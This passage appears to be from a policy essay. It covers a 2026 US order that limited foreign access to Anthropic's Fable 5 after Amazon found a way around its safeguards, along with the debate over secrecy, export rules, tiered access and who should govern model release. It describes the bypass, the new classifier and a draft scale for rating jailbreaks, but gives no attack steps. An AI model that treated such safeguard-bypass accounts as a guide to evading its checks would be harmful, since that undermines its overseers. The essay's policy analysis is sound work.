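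Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He recalled that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks has a point, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for general release should expect officials to worry when someone finds a flaw in its safeguards.

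Anthropic replied that this particular gap in its safeguards was small. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

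Many security experts agreed that the order was a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift it. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and the total later passed 100. The signatories argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported, and that the technique only allowed a security review of code. They also thought it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*.

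Some of these experts work for security companies that benefit from strong models, but their main claim is easy to check by giving other models the same code. Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, the order did not deprive a foreign spy of anything useful for this task.

The government may have had a broader worry, that a small bypass discovered within days of release could be a sign of a larger one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so someone who defeated all of Fable's safeguards would get abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. That risk would have been a good reason to test the safeguards again, and perhaps to suspend Fable for everyone in the meantime, but it was a poor reason to single out foreigners, because a jailbreak works just as well for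 an American criminal.

Officials also had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How much more can the attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

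If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this could make future decisions more consistent. But the companies drafting it sell the models or access to them, so someone else should decide what score justifies taking a model offline.

### Objections to government approval

OpenAI agreed to the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol but wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default". It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the arrangement because it expected this to be the surest route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI has a financial reason to object, since it loses sales while it waits, but the harm to defenders is real because a list of about 20 customers leaves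 out nearly all of them.

There is also a free-speech objection. American export and sanctions rules exempt published software and informational materials, partly to protect free access to information. The Harvard Law Review essay says it is arguable that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Legion Legaltech made this argument when it sued the government on 23 June, and also argued that using a model over the internet is not an export. The free-speech argument is more persuasive for asking Fable about a poem than for an agent using it to break into a computer, but Lutnick's order covered both uses.

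Other critics objected to the secrecy. Commerce does not publish "is informed" letters, and the public learned the terms of this one from Bloomberg and Anthropic. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve it. At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. House members had raised similar questions on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

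Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Before June, Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, so some people suspected that the government was targeting it. The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later weaken that suspicion somewhat, although OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order like Anthropic's.

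The experts' open letter proposed a fairer procedure. According to Defense One (2026), the signatories asked for democratic rule-making with advice from industry and academia, and for enforcement that first gives companies time to fix a problem. A fixed repair period would have suited the Amazon technique, but it would be too slow for a jailbreak that attackers were already using against a power grid.

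### Customers outside the United States

The insurance firm in Vienna lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, along with everyone else. It could have moved its claims work to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, the firm's American competitors would have kept Fable 5, the better model.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations, after Lutnick's letter of 26 June. On 30 June, the day the licence requirement ended, the company was still coordinating with the government about restoring it to other partners at home and abroad. Officials evidently kept some influence over who got access, even without a legal requirement.

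RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this episode as an example of securitisation, which means treating an issue as so threatening that a small group may settle it outside ordinary politics. The commentary accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access, but objects that people given less access can't see the criteria or appeal the decision. It contrasts the secret threshold in the American executive order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published law when officials may demand information about a model and evaluate it.

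The commentary predicts that other countries will respond by building their own models or relying more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. An American rule meant to keep technology from adversaries could therefore bring Chinese developers more customers. A group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

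Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, doubt that many countries can afford to train their own frontier models. They estimate that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that matched a $100 million model today would have to spend between $800 million and $4.3 billion to train a frontier model three years later. They also estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems.

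Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers in their own countries, keep open-weight models as a fallback, and share resources with their neighbours. They also want governments to train specialists and fix basic security failings. Because these failings still account for most successful break-ins, Woodward and Rogoyski regard losing access to a frontier model as a danger that will grow but is not yet an emergency.

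An open-weight fallback would serve some users better than others. The Viennese firm could switch to one for insurance claims and perhaps notice little difference. A national cyber agency would notice a bigger difference, because the strongest closed models completed July's simulated network attack six or seven times as often as Kimi K3.

A guarantee of access could help such an agency, but a company can't give a reliable one. When the Commerce Department issued its order, Anthropic's allied customers had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and no contract would have let Anthropic ignore the law. The US government would have to make the promise itself, for example by committing to give allies a month's notice except in an emergency.

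### Three ways to set the rules

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes dividing AI systems into three tiers. Almost anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses could use stronger ones for exploration, with registration and identity checks that tighten as the models improve. The strongest models would be open only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with records of who used them.

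Toh and Jain consider three groups that could assign models to these tiers. Developers are quick but lack independent verification, and regulators have authority but tend to be slow and to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer the third group, independent evaluation bodies. The table compares the three choices in light of what happened in June.

| | Companies alone | Governments | Independent bodies |
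|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Know their models and safeguards best | Have intelligence about attackers, but need technical testers | Would need skilled staff and deep access to models |
| Accountability | Customers can leave but often can't appeal | Courts and voters can act if orders are public | Depends on the law that creates them |
| Speed | Can change access within hours | Can stop a model in a day; legislation is slow | Could be slow unless they have emergency procedures |
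| Conflicts of interest | Earn money from access and compete with some customers | May favour domestic firms or punish critics | May depend on governments or industry for money |

Anthropic had the technical knowledge to show that other models could reproduce Amazon's results, but it had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. The government could act against that interest, yet it took 18 days to reverse an order it had never publicly justified in detail. An independent body with access to the models could probably have repeated the comparison within a few days and published a summary. Nobody has tested whether such a body could work that quickly.

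Toh and Jain would give this role to national AI safety institutes, which may not be independent enough. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary issued the June order, and Britain's AISI is also a government body. For decisions across borders, they suggest an organisation like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that let computers communicate. Engineers choose to adopt those standards because otherwise their equipment wouldn't work with everyone else's, but a developer that ignored an access standard might gain customers, so governments would have to enforce the rules.

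The way tiers are assigned also needs to change. A model gets a tier for each of its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its intended use and safety record, and the highest of these applies. Claude Fable 5.2's capability would probably put it in the top tier however good its safeguards were, because better safeguards only ease the conditions within a tier. The insurance firm might then need vetting to draft letters about dented doors. Assigning a tier to each combination of a model and its safeguards would avoid this, and would let a regulator treat Fable and Mythos differently, as Anthropic does.

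The best arrangement is probably for legislators to set the criteria and say when the government may suspend a model, for independent testers to judge whether a model meets those criteria, and for companies to select customers under published rules with a right of appeal. Suspensions should come with written reasons and expire unless officials renew them. On 12 June, Anthropic called for something close to this, a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This arrangement would also bind Anthropic, which did not name the organisations it added to Project Glasswing that month.

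### The rules at the end of 2026

The executive order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. In July, Kessler called the order the current framework and expected more rules on releasing frontier models. But he told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". By the end of September, Google was taking part in a voluntary scheme that gave the government early access to its models.

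Anthropic has promised the government early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that officials can test both. It will also report serious jailbreaks and contribute computing power for government research. These commitments give officials more information before a release, but they don't give them a legal right to choose the customers.

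A government-approved customer list has not become the normal way to release a model. OpenAI began opening GPT-6 Astra to ordinary paying customers a day after its first partners got it, and OpenAI itself chose the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber. But withdrawing the June order did not settle whether using a model counts as an export, so a future commerce secretary could try the same approach.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can request documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. According to RUSI's commentary, developers are wary of giving the office access because it also regulates them. None of these powers would let the EU make an American company keep supplying a model that the US government had ordered it to withhold.
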